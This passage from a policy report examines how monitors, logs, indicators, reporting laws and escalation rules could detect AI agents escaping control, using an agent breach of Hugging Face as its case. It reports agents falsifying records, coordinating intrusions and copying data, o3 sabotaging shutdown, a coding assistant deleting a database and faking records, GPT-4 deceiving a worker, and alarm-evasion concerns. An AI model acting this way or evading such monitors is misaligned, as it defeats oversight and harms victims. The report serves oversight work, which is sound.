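| In a company's cloud account, on a provider's model | The provider and the company | The company | Almost nothing, barring a leak |
| Inside a product that a software vendor sells | The vendor | The vendor; each client gets a filtered view | The vendor's general security record |
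| On the user's machine, calling a provider's model | The provider | The user | Connections to the provider, if the outsider runs the network |
| On the user's machine, with an open-weight model | The user | The user | Only what the agent does to other people's systems |

Some providers let business customers switch off the logging of prompts and answers, so a provider that wants to help a monitor may have no logs to share. Companies may also delete logs before a monitor needs them. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, its agents' first notes to one another, from 12 May, would have disappeared a month before the breach of Hugging Face, and nobody could have traced the behaviour back to those notes.

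Even complete logs can be misleading. A model's written reasoning may not be what determined its actions, and some of OpenAI's agents altered their own records. A developer's experience with its own agents may also be a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's offices, with poor results at first and much better ones later. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

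A monitor seldom needs a copy of these logs, which companies can fairly object to sharing because they contain trade secrets. On 13 July, Hugging Face could have given a monitor the times of the attack and the network addresses involved, and the monitor could have asked each large developer to search its own logs for a match. Such a request reveals nothing about how a company trains its models, and it might have identified OpenAI several days sooner. The monitor would still need the right to inspect logs on a company's premises, in case the company searched carelessly or gave a false answer.

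One specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that companies were "deeply unlikely" to share safety data voluntarily. OpenAI let METR examine its records a few weeks later, but only after the breach was public and on OpenAI's terms. Such occasional access is too slow for a warning system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped to supervise agents or intervene in their actions. They also doubt that disclosure by providers is enough when several companies share responsibility for one agent.

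### Cloud companies and inference providers

Running a trained model is called inference, and an inference provider does it for customers on its own machines. The provider knows which account sent each request, when it arrived and what it cost. Unless logging is off, the provider also knows the contents of each request. A cloud company that only rents out machines mainly knows who is paying and how much data goes in and out.

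Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to inference providers the best place to detect an agent outside human control. An agent decides what to do by sending text to a model, and if it depends on one of the strongest models, each request passes through one of a few companies. A cybersecurity director told the team that such models need at least eight to 16 specialised chips, and called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

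The argument is sensible, but that judgement comes from one interview. The paper rates this traffic as medium for ease of detection, below several other traces. Many ordinary programs now contact the same providers, so a connection means little unless its volume or timing is extraordinary. The paper is also inconsistent in saying that nobody needs special access to monitor this traffic while accepting elsewhere that most of the relevant records are not public. A network operator can see that a computer contacted a provider and how much data it sent, but not the content, which is encrypted. The general public can see none of this. The claim is therefore more useful as advice to providers about their own customers than as a plan for outside investigators.

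Bills are a poor way to detect a single agent. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce five million tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. A company that already spends thousands of dollars a day on AI would hardly notice. Seven hundred such agents would cost $52,500 a day, which somebody should question. However, an agent that steals computing power may never appear on a bill.

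Providers can also check their customers' identities, as banks do. This gives an investigator a name to start from and makes it harder to open many accounts. It does little to prevent the use of stolen keys, because the account belongs to a real customer who has passed the check. An agent may also persuade a person to pass a check on its behalf. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for IST (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), describes a test before the release of GPT-4 in which the model hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it denied this and invented an excuse.

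An agent that runs an open-weight model on its operator's own hardware never contacts an inference provider. Several of the specialists thought this a minor problem for now, because models that fit on a home computer reason poorly. That is less reassuring given the replication results for Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one rented chip. Demand for modified models is also high. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 8,608 modified models with weakened safeguards, which people had downloaded from Hugging Face 43.1 million times. The modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

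The download may be the last trace a locally run system leaves before it acts on somebody else's computer. Bollinger and colleagues propose a shared database to which people running local agents could contribute logs. This might help researchers learn what normal activity looks like, but careless operators are unlikely to join and malicious ones won't. A lack of incidents in providers' records is therefore no evidence that local systems are behaving well.

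### The systems that agents act on

Hugging Face found the July breach in its own security records. The owner of an attacked system can see which accounts the attacker used, what it touched and where the data went, even if the attacker runs on a private machine and has no provider. Owners also have a good reason to cooperate, although some will worry about their reputation or about revealing a weakness they haven't fixed.

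These records are much worse at showing whether the attacker was an AI system. One of the specialists said security teams don't normally record whether an attack involved AI, because the answer doesn't change how they stop the attack. Another recommended treating agents like human intruders, and thought it futile to look for technical differences between the two because agents increasingly use the same browsers and tools as people.

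Three of the specialists assessed possible signs of an autonomous agent, and all three doubted that timing would be reliable. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but a later agent could be told to stop at night. The specialists had more confidence in effort out of proportion to the task. A human intruder disguising code might rewrite one function and rename a few variables, while an agent might disguise the entire program because the extra work is easy for it. Great skill used on a trivial target would be suspicious for the same reason.

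Excess is a plausible sign, but a person using an AI tool would produce much the same pattern. Recognizing excess also requires some idea of the attacker's goal, and Hugging Face couldn't have guessed that the intruders wanted to know how a test was graded.

Automatic searches for unusual behaviour have a poor record. A security engineer who had worked on them told the team that "we never really succeeded at that". Lists of known attack patterns compiled by people have worked better. A monitor could collect these patterns from each victim and pass them to others. This would have helped any company the agents approached after Hugging Face.

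### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents when it uses somebody else's system. In a simple version, the broker would register its agent with an issuer, which would give the agent a secret digital key. The agent would sign each booking request with the key. The port would check the signature and log a number that the issuer could connect to the broker. If rivals' containers started moving down the queue, the port could find out the same day whom to call.

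A monitor would need permission to combine the issuer's record of who registered the agent with the port's record of what the agent did. In July, the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence served as an accidental identifier. A working system of labels would have made the connection less dependent on luck.

An identifier can't prove which model an agent runs on, because the owner may change the model without telling the issuer. If the agent copies itself, the copies may all use the same key, and someone can also steal the key. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser can pass for a person and present no identifier. Identifiers would become more useful as honest operators adopted them, because a port could then restrict software that lacks one.

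A permanent label would also let websites follow a person's agent from a pharmacy to a bank to a political party. The issuer could prevent this by giving the agent a different number for each site and connecting the numbers only when a site reports harm. This would protect people from the sites but not from the issuer, so there should be more than one issuer, and none should keep a record of every visit.

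### Conversations that users share

People often post conversations in which a chatbot lied to them or a coding agent ignored an instruction. The Loss of Control Observatory collects these posts from public platforms and searches them for signs of scheming, in which an AI system pursues a hidden goal while avoiding oversight. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it analysed over 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026 and identified 698 credible incidents. The number of incidents was 4.9 times higher in the last month than in the first.

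The incidents include an AI model that kept up a deception for months and another that deceived a different model to get around a restriction. In a third case, an agent published a hostile article about a software developer after he rejected its proposed code change. Such cases are valuable because they come from real use, may involve behavior the AI's developer never tested for, and can be collected by a monitor without anyone's permission.

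The 698 incidents are about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this percentage doesn't measure how often AI systems scheme, because people are more likely to post a conversation when something strange happened. The rise in incidents could mean that models behaved worse, that more people were using agents, or that sharing such stories had become popular. To separate these explanations, the Observatory would need to know how many sessions took place on each model every month, which only the providers can tell it.

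If reviewers wrongly classified even 0.3% of ordinary transcripts as scheming, they would also add about 550 false incidents. Some posts may be jokes or leave out the instruction that prompted the behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues mention a social network marketed as being for AI agents only, where people turned out to run or direct many of the accounts.

They nevertheless make transcript collection one of their three priorities. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who co-wrote the Observatory's report, was the expert adviser on their study, so their endorsement isn't entirely independent. The method seems worth continuing, mainly to discover new kinds of misbehaviour. When several unconnected users post the same odd behaviour from one model, the monitor can ask the model's developer to look for more cases.

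### Incident databases and whistleblowers

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports from the press and from volunteers. Anyone can search them, and they can preserve details that later coverage drops. They may be especially useful for finding agents that run on private machines, because a complaint from someone who dealt with the agent could be the only public sign that it existed. But a case enters a database only if somebody notices it, suspects an AI system and decides to report it. A rising total may reflect more press attention rather than more incidents, and one event can appear several times under different headlines.

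Employees can tell a monitor what a company knew and when. For example, OpenAI let its June test continue after an alert, and an employee who disagreed could have told a monitor. The monitor could not have learned from outside measurements that the company had received the alert and misread it.

To hear from whistleblowers, a monitor needs a secure way for them to make contact, staff who can understand technical evidence, and legal protection for those who speak. Whistleblowers may have incomplete information or a grievance, so the monitor should treat a tip as a reason to request particular records. Resignations and job advertisements are much weaker evidence, although Bollinger and colleagues list them among the things to watch. They also note that Anthropic accidentally exposed its internal risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, weeks before it announced the model. Investigators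 should read such material when it appears but can't rely on accidental disclosures.

### Two watch lists and the July breach

Unlike Bollinger's team, which starts from records, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues start from behaviour. Their February 2026 report adapts a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. An indicator is a behaviour that might precede a loss of control, and an indication is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Analysts agree on the indicators beforehand so they know what to look for and can plan a response.

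The report draws on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy specialists, follow-up interviews, and two exercises in which participants acted out a crisis. It proposes seven indicators: scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, drift (a gradual decline in good behaviour) and goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere, such as pleasing users instead of helping them.

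One of the report's indications dates from 2025, when a coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated orders to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and wrongly claimed that the data was beyond recovery. Another comes from an experiment by Palisade, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common in later tests, but some models still did it. The report also includes the security flaws that researchers found in about 12% of AI-generated code files. Including them seems too broad, because human programmers also write insecure code, and a list that covers ordinary mistakes will trigger constant warnings.

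Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which of their warning levels the world has reached. But they write that all seven indicators have already appeared in products as well as experiments, which by their definitions means at least Level 2. The database case alone could justify Level 3, since one criterion for that level is two indicators in the same system. IST later rated the Hugging Face breach as Level 2. Analysts would need tighter criteria to compare levels over time.

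The two lists are useful together. Unauthorised acquisition of resources should produce unusual network connections or permission requests, which a provider or victim might notice. Scheming is mostly visible in a developer's logs, as a mismatch between what a model wrote in its reasoning and what it did.

Bollinger and colleagues published their framework in June and acknowledged that they had not validated it against a real incident, because nobody had confirmed one. The breach a month later allows a rough check of the framework. The first three columns of the table give their 12 traces and ratings, and the last is a judgement based on the public record.

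| Trace | Ease of detection | Value | Did it appear in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users share | High | High | No; the agents had no users |
| Far more effort or skill than the task needs | High | High | Partly, but Hugging Face didn't know the task |
| Traffic to inference providers | Medium | High | Probably only inside OpenAI |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High | Partly; agents tried to falsify records, which only OpenAI held |
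| Unexpected connections or copies | Low; high with regulatory access | High | Yes, in both companies' records |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium | No |
| Activity in public code, including leaked keys | High | Medium | Yes; agents found exposed credentials online |
| Incident databases | High | Medium | Only after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Vendors' security records | Medium | Medium | Unclear |
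| Recurring habits in how agents set up infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Unclear |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | Yes, in both companies' records |
| Nonstop or inhumanly fast activity | Medium | Low | Yes; about 3,900 actions a day |

The two best-rated traces would have given little or no help. Most of the traces that did appear were in the private records of OpenAI or Hugging Face. A member of the public could have found the exposed credentials, and reporting them might have prevented the breach, but the credentials didn't indicate that an AI agent was involved. The list also has no separate entry for a victim's security logs, which is how the breach was discovered.

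One incident isn't enough to judge the list. The breach began in a company's internal test, and shared transcripts would probably be more useful when a consumer product misbehaves. Still, the breach suggests that a monitor should make agreements with likely victims, such as hosting sites, ports and hospitals, before it spends heavily on watching network traffic.

### Ten incidents among ten million sessions

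A monitor that screens a large provider's records will face a problem that a better detector only partly solves. Suppose the provider handles 10 million sessions a day and ten of them are real incidents. A detector catches 99% of real incidents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary sessions:

real alarms = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

false alarms = 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, because ordinary sessions are so much more common. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, a day's alarms take about 1,670 hours to review, or roughly 240 people working seven hours each. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one ordinary session in a million.

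Staged review reduces the load by spending more effort on fewer cases. In this example, a second automatic reviewer examines each alarm with more context, such as the agent's permissions and the owner of the system it contacted. It keeps 95% of the real incidents and 2% of the false alarms. Analysts then check the remaining alarms and keep 95% of the real incidents and 5% of the false alarms among them.

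| After this stage | Real incidents left | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Second automatic reviewer | 9.4 | 200 |
| Analysts | 8.9 | 10 |

The analysts now have about 210 cases a day, which five people can handle. Investigators receive about 19, and nearly half are real incidents. The drawback is that the whole process misses about one incident a day.

These rates are invented, and they apply only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If the second reviewer is a similar model reading the same text, it may repeat the first one's errors and remove few false alarms. The second reviewer should use different evidence and preferably come from a different developer. Bollinger and colleagues recommend a similar division of work, in which AI does the first pass and people make the judgements.

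Grouping alarms can help even more. One flagged session is weak evidence, but 50 flagged sessions that contact the same outside company in one afternoon are unlikely to be a coincidence. They could have an innocent common cause, such as a software update, but an analyst can check for that once for the whole group.

The monitor also has to find out what it misses. Rereading rejected alarms would be slow, because the second reviewer rejects about 9,800 a day and only one every two days is a real incident. An analyst who reread 100 a day would find a real incident about every 200 days. The monitor could measure its misses faster by planting simulated incidents in the data and counting how many reach the analysts.

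### Privacy and the security of the monitor

Each false alarm may also expose an innocent person's session. At 10,000 false alarms a day, monitoring one provider could expose more than 3.6 million sessions a year. People discuss illnesses, debts and legal trouble with AI systems, and in some countries a record of their political questions could put them in prison. This is a serious objection to mass screening, even if everyone at the monitor is honest.

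Staged review partly addresses the privacy concern. If both automatic stages run on the provider's machines, analysts see about 200 false alarms a day, and the provider can remove names before passing them on. The monitor can also look only at what agents do. To investigate an intrusion at a port, it needs to know that an agent connected to the port's server, but it seldom needs to know what else the user discussed. This would miss some deception that happens only in conversation, but actions are usually better evidence of altered models, collusion and replication.

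None of this prevents a government from later using the same system to look for dissidents. Regular outside audits and a ban on other uses would help, but a future government could repeal the ban. The safest protection is never to build a central store of conversations. Public transcripts need care too, since someone who posts one may not have thought about the other people named in it.

A central store of data would also be at risk of theft. Bollinger and colleagues warn that a monitor would be a valuable target for spies and perhaps for AI systems that treat it as a threat. Even a small monitor would hold reports of unfixed weaknesses. It should leave raw logs where they are, request extracts and delete the extracts when a case closes.

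Detection methods are also sensitive, because anyone who knows exactly what triggers an alarm can avoid setting it off. Bollinger and colleagues publish their general framework but would restrict the details to trusted practitioners. That is reasonable, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the methods work. An agent's logs may also contain text written to mislead the model that reviews them, so that model should have no passwords, no internet access and no power to close a case by itself.

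### What a monitor would track

The table brings these sources together for altered models, interacting agents and replication. "Agreement" means that the holder could share the information voluntarily.

| Risk | Signal | Holder | Access needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified models | Uploads that match a registered model's fingerprint | Hosting platforms | Public files, or agreement with the host | Models that people share privately |
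| Modified models | Popular versions that advertise weak refusals | Hosting platforms | None; the pages are public | One download can serve many users |
| Modified models | Harm that a victim connects to an altered model | The victim and the operator | The victim's report and the operator's copy of the model | The operator may be unknown or may delete the model |
| Agent interaction | Messages and files that agents exchange | The developer or operator | Inspection on the premises, or a legal duty to disclose | Hidden messages, and logging that is switched off |
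| Agent interaction | Actions that fit together on a shared platform | The platform, such as the port | Agreement with the platform | Permitted cooperation and common causes look similar |
| Agent interaction | Agent identifiers | Issuers and platforms | Permission to match the two sets of records | Stolen labels, and agents without any |
| Replication | Very large transfers out of a developer's network | The developer | Inspection on the premises, or a legal duty to disclose | An agent that copies an open-weight model instead |
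| Replication | Unexplained new sessions on a customer's account | The inference provider | Agreement or legal power, with privacy limits | Local models, and use spread thinly over many stolen keys |
| Replication | Model software on a machine whose owner didn't install it | The machine's owner or cloud company | The owner's report | Owners without security staff |
| Replication | The same intrusion method in several countries | Victims and internet providers | Sharing across borders | Each holder may see only one case and not report it |

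## Who must report an incident, to whom and how fast

Companies hold much of the evidence a monitor needs but seldom have a reason to volunteer it. The EU and California therefore require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. US agencies have also asked for voluntary reports. These rules all rely on the developer to notice an incident and judge whether it qualifies.

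### Duties and deadlines

Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Code of Practice sets this deadline at two to 15 days for companies that have signed it. The first report can be short. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

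California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office must also accept reports from the public, so a victim such as Hugging Face can file one. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content since 2023, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). That rule covers the content a model produces but not an agent's actions.

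Three US agencies wrote the voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026): the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to Frances Green's summary in National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including the owners of systems it only passed through on the way to its target. They should then share control incidents and near misses with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA.

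Earlier in October, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had demanded more, saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The day before the agencies published their guidance, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

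| Rule and trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days | AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU Code: a death | 10 days | AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | AI Office | No duty to publish |
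| California SB 53: critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| California SB 53: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | No duty to publish |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027: safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
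| US practices (voluntary): control incident or near miss | None | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA | "As early as feasible", where appropriate |
| White House task force: incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Not settled |

The wording on early publication comes from The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's network. The Code sets a deadline for reporting it, but the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a company could argue that self-exfiltration with no known harm doesn't count. SB 53 covers the loss of weights only if it leads to death or injury. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, object that a developer who sees weights leave its network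 usually can't see what happens to them afterwards. By the time someone can confirm harm, it may be too late to contain the copies.

Some agent incidents fall outside all three laws. Hoefer recounts that in May and August 2026, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, so only the voluntary US practices clearly apply. Anthropic still reported the episode to the government.

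### When the clock starts

The legal deadlines begin when a developer learns of an incident, which can be long after it happened. On 18 July, another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that the tip went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic told the police in early October, so even a very strict deadline would have brought the report forward by only a few days. According to the same article, Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

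OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, a day after discovering its part in it, so the deadlines would have made no difference to that announcement either. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August.

The length of the deadline would have mattered more in June. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of its package service, counting from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June under a 72-hour deadline and on 2 July under a five-day one. Under a 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, a day after the breach of Hugging Face's servers began. Even if California's law had covered near misses and internal incidents, its 15-day deadline could therefore have allowed the warning to come too late to help.

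In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The concern is reasonable, but the Code largely addresses it by separating the first report from the final one. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion within days, although a full explanation took until late August.

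Reporting deadlines don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. To uncover those, a regulator could require developers to test their monitoring and, whenever they find an incident, to search older records for similar behaviour, as OpenAI did after the breach.

### What a report contains

SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The report is quick to complete but gives an analyst little to compare across incidents.

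The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a fuller reporting form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four existing systems: a classification of AI systems, the volunteer-run AI Incident Database, a portal on product recalls and a monitor that collects press reports. It kept the criteria that appeared in at least three of the four and added some that supplied essential details.

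This method favours facts that older systems already recorded. Of the 88 candidates, 17 described harm, while only five described an AI system's tasks, outputs and autonomy. The form therefore suits reports of a faulty product or a biased decision better than reports of an agent that leaves its test environment.

In March 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a way to connect separate collections of incident reports. The first part, *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), describes a kind of directory. Each entry is a small file giving the type, name, address and contact details of a resource, such as an incident database, and who may use it. Any connected server can keep a copy of the directory, so countries don't have to agree on a central owner. *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026) contains the reporting form, which follows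 the OECD's structure. A third part covers security incidents.

ETSI separated the common form from the security one because it found that people working on AI safety need different information from people working on AI security. NIST may divide its main guidance on incidents in a similar way, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. But the Hugging Face breach was both a safety and a security incident. The victim's security team might have filed a report in one database and OpenAI's safety team in another. A directory would help an analyst find both databases, but somebody would still have to notice that the two reports described the same event.

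An international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is also in development. Slides published by NIST describe a working draft that turns the OECD framework into a minimum set of facts for describing an incident. The draft doesn't cover how an organisation should run a reporting system.

### The Hugging Face breach on the OECD form

The OECD sorts its criteria into eight groups. The table shows what Hugging Face could have entered when it disclosed the breach on 16 July and what the companies and investigators could have added by late August.

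| Group | Hugging Face, 16 July | Added by late August |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Intrusion by autonomous agents; access cut off on 13 July | First action on 9 July; servers compromised from 11 July |
| Harm details | Unauthorised access to internal systems | Code run on 41 servers; four private repositories copied |
| People and planet | Hugging Face and possibly its users | Customers of two other companies |
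| Economic context | Hosting of AI models and datasets | AI development and testing |
| Data and input | Unknown | Training runs that had rewarded some cheating |
| AI model | Unknown | An unreleased research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Task and output | Intrusion without visible human direction; purpose unknown | A hacking test with many impossible tasks |
| Other information | Police informed | Credentials cancelled; two investigation reports published |

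The form would have worked fairly well for Hugging Face, because a victim can describe the event and the harm while leaving the model blank. It would have been less useful for reporting OpenAI's part in the incident, because none of the eight groups specifically covers the limits an operator set for an agent or the permissions the agent had. Perset and colleagues accept that regulators may want extra guidelines for people with privileged access, on matters such as causes and mitigations.

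For agent incidents, those guidelines should cover which limit the agents breached, what credentials they held, how many took part and how they communicated. In this case, about 700 agents coordinated through a message board, and OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service that hosted it. The form should also record anything the agents left behind, since later agents used old keys and code to regain access to OpenAI's systems. It should give separate dates for when the incident happened, when the operator found it and when the operator told the victim, so that readers can tell whether a delay came from poor monitoring or slow notification.

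The US practices already point in this direction. Green writes that voluntary reports should focus on what an agent did without authorization and why, not only on which systems it compromised. It would also be useful for reports to describe the evidence. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system can respond differently the next time, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports. Running the system again may therefore not replace lost logs.

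### When an incident should go beyond one country

An escalation rule states when a report must pass to a higher or international level. Gomez and colleagues built one from the EU's rules, SB 53 and practice in fields such as public health, nuclear power and finance. They began with 27 possible considerations and kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and could be applied with the information available early on. They excluded intent because investigators rarely know it at the start. International health rules also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

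The final version has eight criteria, which an assessor considers in order. The assessor first checks that AI helped cause the incident and that it isn't in an excluded field, such as military use. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the loss of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system evading its developer's control.

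For anything else, the assessor asks whether the incident belongs to a pattern and grades the harm on a five-level scale. An incident that isn't severe enough can still qualify if it may spread across borders or cause irreversible harm in other countries. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness other developers may share. The outcome is escalation, no action or an alert, which passes on information or offers help without mobilising other governments.

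Gomez and colleagues tried the rule on ten real or alleged incidents. Five led to escalation:

- a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code
- sexualised images that thousands of people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- a group of Russian influence campaigns
- a Russian network of websites that planted propaganda in AI training data

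Two of the five incidents led to alerts. In one, researchers found an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens that belonged to Moltbook, a platform for agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The three incidents that led to no action were an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

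The Grok case shows the value of looking for patterns, because a rule that judged each image separately could have missed the scale of the harm. Looking for patterns in developers' systems would not have revealed the Russian influence campaigns, which left no signal there and had to be found by intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors. Chatbot-related psychological harm is a continuing condition with no obvious starting event, so regulators would first need to agree on a normal level and then watch for increases.

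These tests help find gaps, but they don't measure accuracy. The team that wrote the rule also judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently.

Loss of control was among the weakest areas. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado attribute this to poor definitions, because researchers still don't understand well how such incidents unfold or what harm they cause. Evidence is also hard to get, because developers are usually the only ones who can see the early signs and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report them. None of the ten incidents was a clear escape from a developer. The coding agent came closest, but nobody had identified its operator or model, so an assessor couldn't tell whether anyone had lost control of it.

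### The same breach under the escalation rule

The Hugging Face breach came three months after Gomez and colleagues published their rule. The table applies the eight criteria to what each company knew at the time. The answers are judgements, especially those on severity.

| Criterion | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI help cause it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the field excluded? | Probably not, but the attacker was unknown | No |
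| Does it require immediate escalation? | Impossible to tell without knowing whose agents they were | Depends on the meaning of "control" |
| Is it part of a pattern? | No known link | Yes; agents had taken over the package service in June |
| Is the harm severe? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Could it spread across borders? | Yes; the attacker might have had other targets | Yes, until OpenAI had traced everything the agents had taken |
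| Is there irreversible harm abroad? | Unclear | Unclear; nobody can recall copied data |
| Does it reveal a weakness others may share? | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | At least an alert | An alert or escalation |

An alert on 16 July would have been valuable, because it could have prompted every large developer to search its logs. The case for escalating on 20 July depends largely on whether OpenAI had lost control of agents it didn't know about but could have switched off.

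Gomez and colleagues recommend replacing vague legal terms with measurable ones before an incident occurs. For loss of control, a suitable test might be whether an agent ran commands on an outsider's computer before its operator knew. The breach meets that test, and two people applying it under time pressure would probably agree.

The June takeover of the package service would also have justified an alert as a near miss. But only OpenAI could have applied the rule then, and its staff thought they were dealing with a technical fault in a test.

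### Near misses and the fear of overload

In September, GovAI recommended seven changes to the reporting laws. The amended laws would cover near misses and incidents in training, testing and internal use. They would also require independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace agents, and the preservation of specified data. Governments would test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, regulators would check that they did, and the whole industry would learn from them.

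One objection is that regulators would be overwhelmed with reports. When Congress was considering a law on cyber incidents, Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, testified that the US cybersecurity agency was already "deluged" with unhelpful information (GovCIO Media, *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*).

The known number of agent incidents is small, however. Mitiga's co-founder counts about 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and thinks the true total is probably over 80. His company sells security products, so his estimate may be high, but even 80 is only about 20 a month. Near misses are probably much more common. If there were 50 for every incident, regulators would receive about 1,000 a month, or roughly 50 each working day. Companies could report minor near misses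 in a monthly summary and report separately only those that suggest a new kind of failure or an immediate danger to outsiders.

Near-miss reporting has precedents in aviation, industrial safety and banking, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required it as of April 2026.

### Who else should report

Wei and Heim examined how nine American industries collect incident reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of them had official or other systems in addition to independent databases. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

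Extra reporting channels capture events that the main one misses. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the aviation agency's reporting systems. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that other sources had already submitted.

This is a reason to take reports from victims and employees as well as developers. Under the US practices, companies should open channels for reports from affected outsiders, but Mitiga's co-founder complains that the document is written for laboratories and gives little help to organisations attacked by agents.

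Wei and Heim chose the nine industries because they had well-established reporting systems, and didn't compare them with similar industries that had none. We therefore can't tell from their study how much reporting improves safety. The study is more useful for deciding how to design a reporting system.

### Legal exposure and safe harbour

A candid report may explain what failed, who knew and when. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Companies might respond by writing as little as possible, or by running investigations through their lawyers to keep the findings confidential. Green advises the latter where appropriate, and notes that the US practices don't address legal privilege.

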